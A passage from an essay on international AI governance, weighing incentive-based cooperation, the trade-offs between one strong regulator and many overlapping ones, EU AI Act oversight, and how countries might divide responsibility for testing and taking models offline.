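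Institutions also differ from the students in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. Governments negotiate for years, can punish each other and may see warnings before a disaster. Communication can help too, although in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* it didn't change how committed free riders behaved. But cooperation on AI may be harder because a few companies and two countries dominate the field and may hope to win the race, whereas the students had equal resources and none gained a lead by refusing to pay. The experiment is good evidence that fear of an unknown threshold isn't enough to make people cooperate, but its success rates don't predict how often governments will.

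Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, countries restricted trade with those that didn't join. Governments of large markets could similarly refuse models from companies that don't report incidents. Each company would then know exactly what would shut it out of those markets, even if nobody knows at what point AI would cause a disaster. This approach depends on choosing a good rule. A limit on computing power, for example, can miss dangerous models.

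### Many overlapping bodies or one strong one

A single international body could run each test once and give companies one set of rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an organisation that would set international standards for governing the most advanced models, partly to reduce obstacles to innovation and access.

Europe shows why companies might welcome this. The AI Act applies alongside existing safety laws to products such as medical devices and lifts. A group of countries led by Germany wanted to handle the AI requirements through those safety laws alone, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that they succeeded only for machinery. Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) quotes Andres Ojaver, an Estonian legal consultant, on the added difficulty of fitting the Act together with EU privacy and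 cybersecurity laws.

Some of these complaints are easier to solve than others. A company that faces reporting deadlines of 15 days, 5 days and 72 hours can meet all three by reporting within 72 hours. But if one authority orders it to keep its agents' logs and another orders it to delete the personal data in them, the authorities have to settle the conflict between themselves. Duplicated tests are mostly a scheduling problem. If five governments each test a new model for two weeks, one after another, they delay its release by ten weeks. Sharing the basic results and running their different tests at the same time would cut the delay to two weeks.

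Too many vetoes are a more serious problem. Suppose four regulators each wrongly reject 10% of safe models, independently of each other. If any one of them can block a release, together they will block about 34% of safe models. Governments would then come under pressure to weaken all four regulators.

If a single body does all the work, its failure affects everyone at once. When the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, AISI and METR carried on. If CAISI had been the world's only tester, nobody outside the US government could have learned anything from its work that summer. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore favour several partly independent centres that watch one another, each with its own way of putting pressure on companies.

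When many bodies are involved, each can assume that another is handling the problem. Blomquist and colleagues warn that shared responsibility must not weaken the accountability of leading developers and states. The best arrangement is probably many checkers with different funders, methods and access, but one named authority in each market to make the decisions. A second authority should be able to act if the first hasn't answered a serious warning by a fixed date. If the second authority corrected half of the bad decisions in the four-step example, the share of good decisions would rise from 70% to 85%, and the whole chain would work 49% of the time instead of 40%.

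The EU has begun to divide oversight this way. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the AI Office supervises some systems whose provider also built the underlying model, while national authorities keep responsibility for areas such as policing, border control, courts and banks. Countries can divide the work too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they don't need identical rules, but do need to look for gaps when companies develop, deploy and use AI across borders. If a company trains a model in one country, runs it in a second and sells it in a third, the three governments should agree in advance which of them will order it taken offline.
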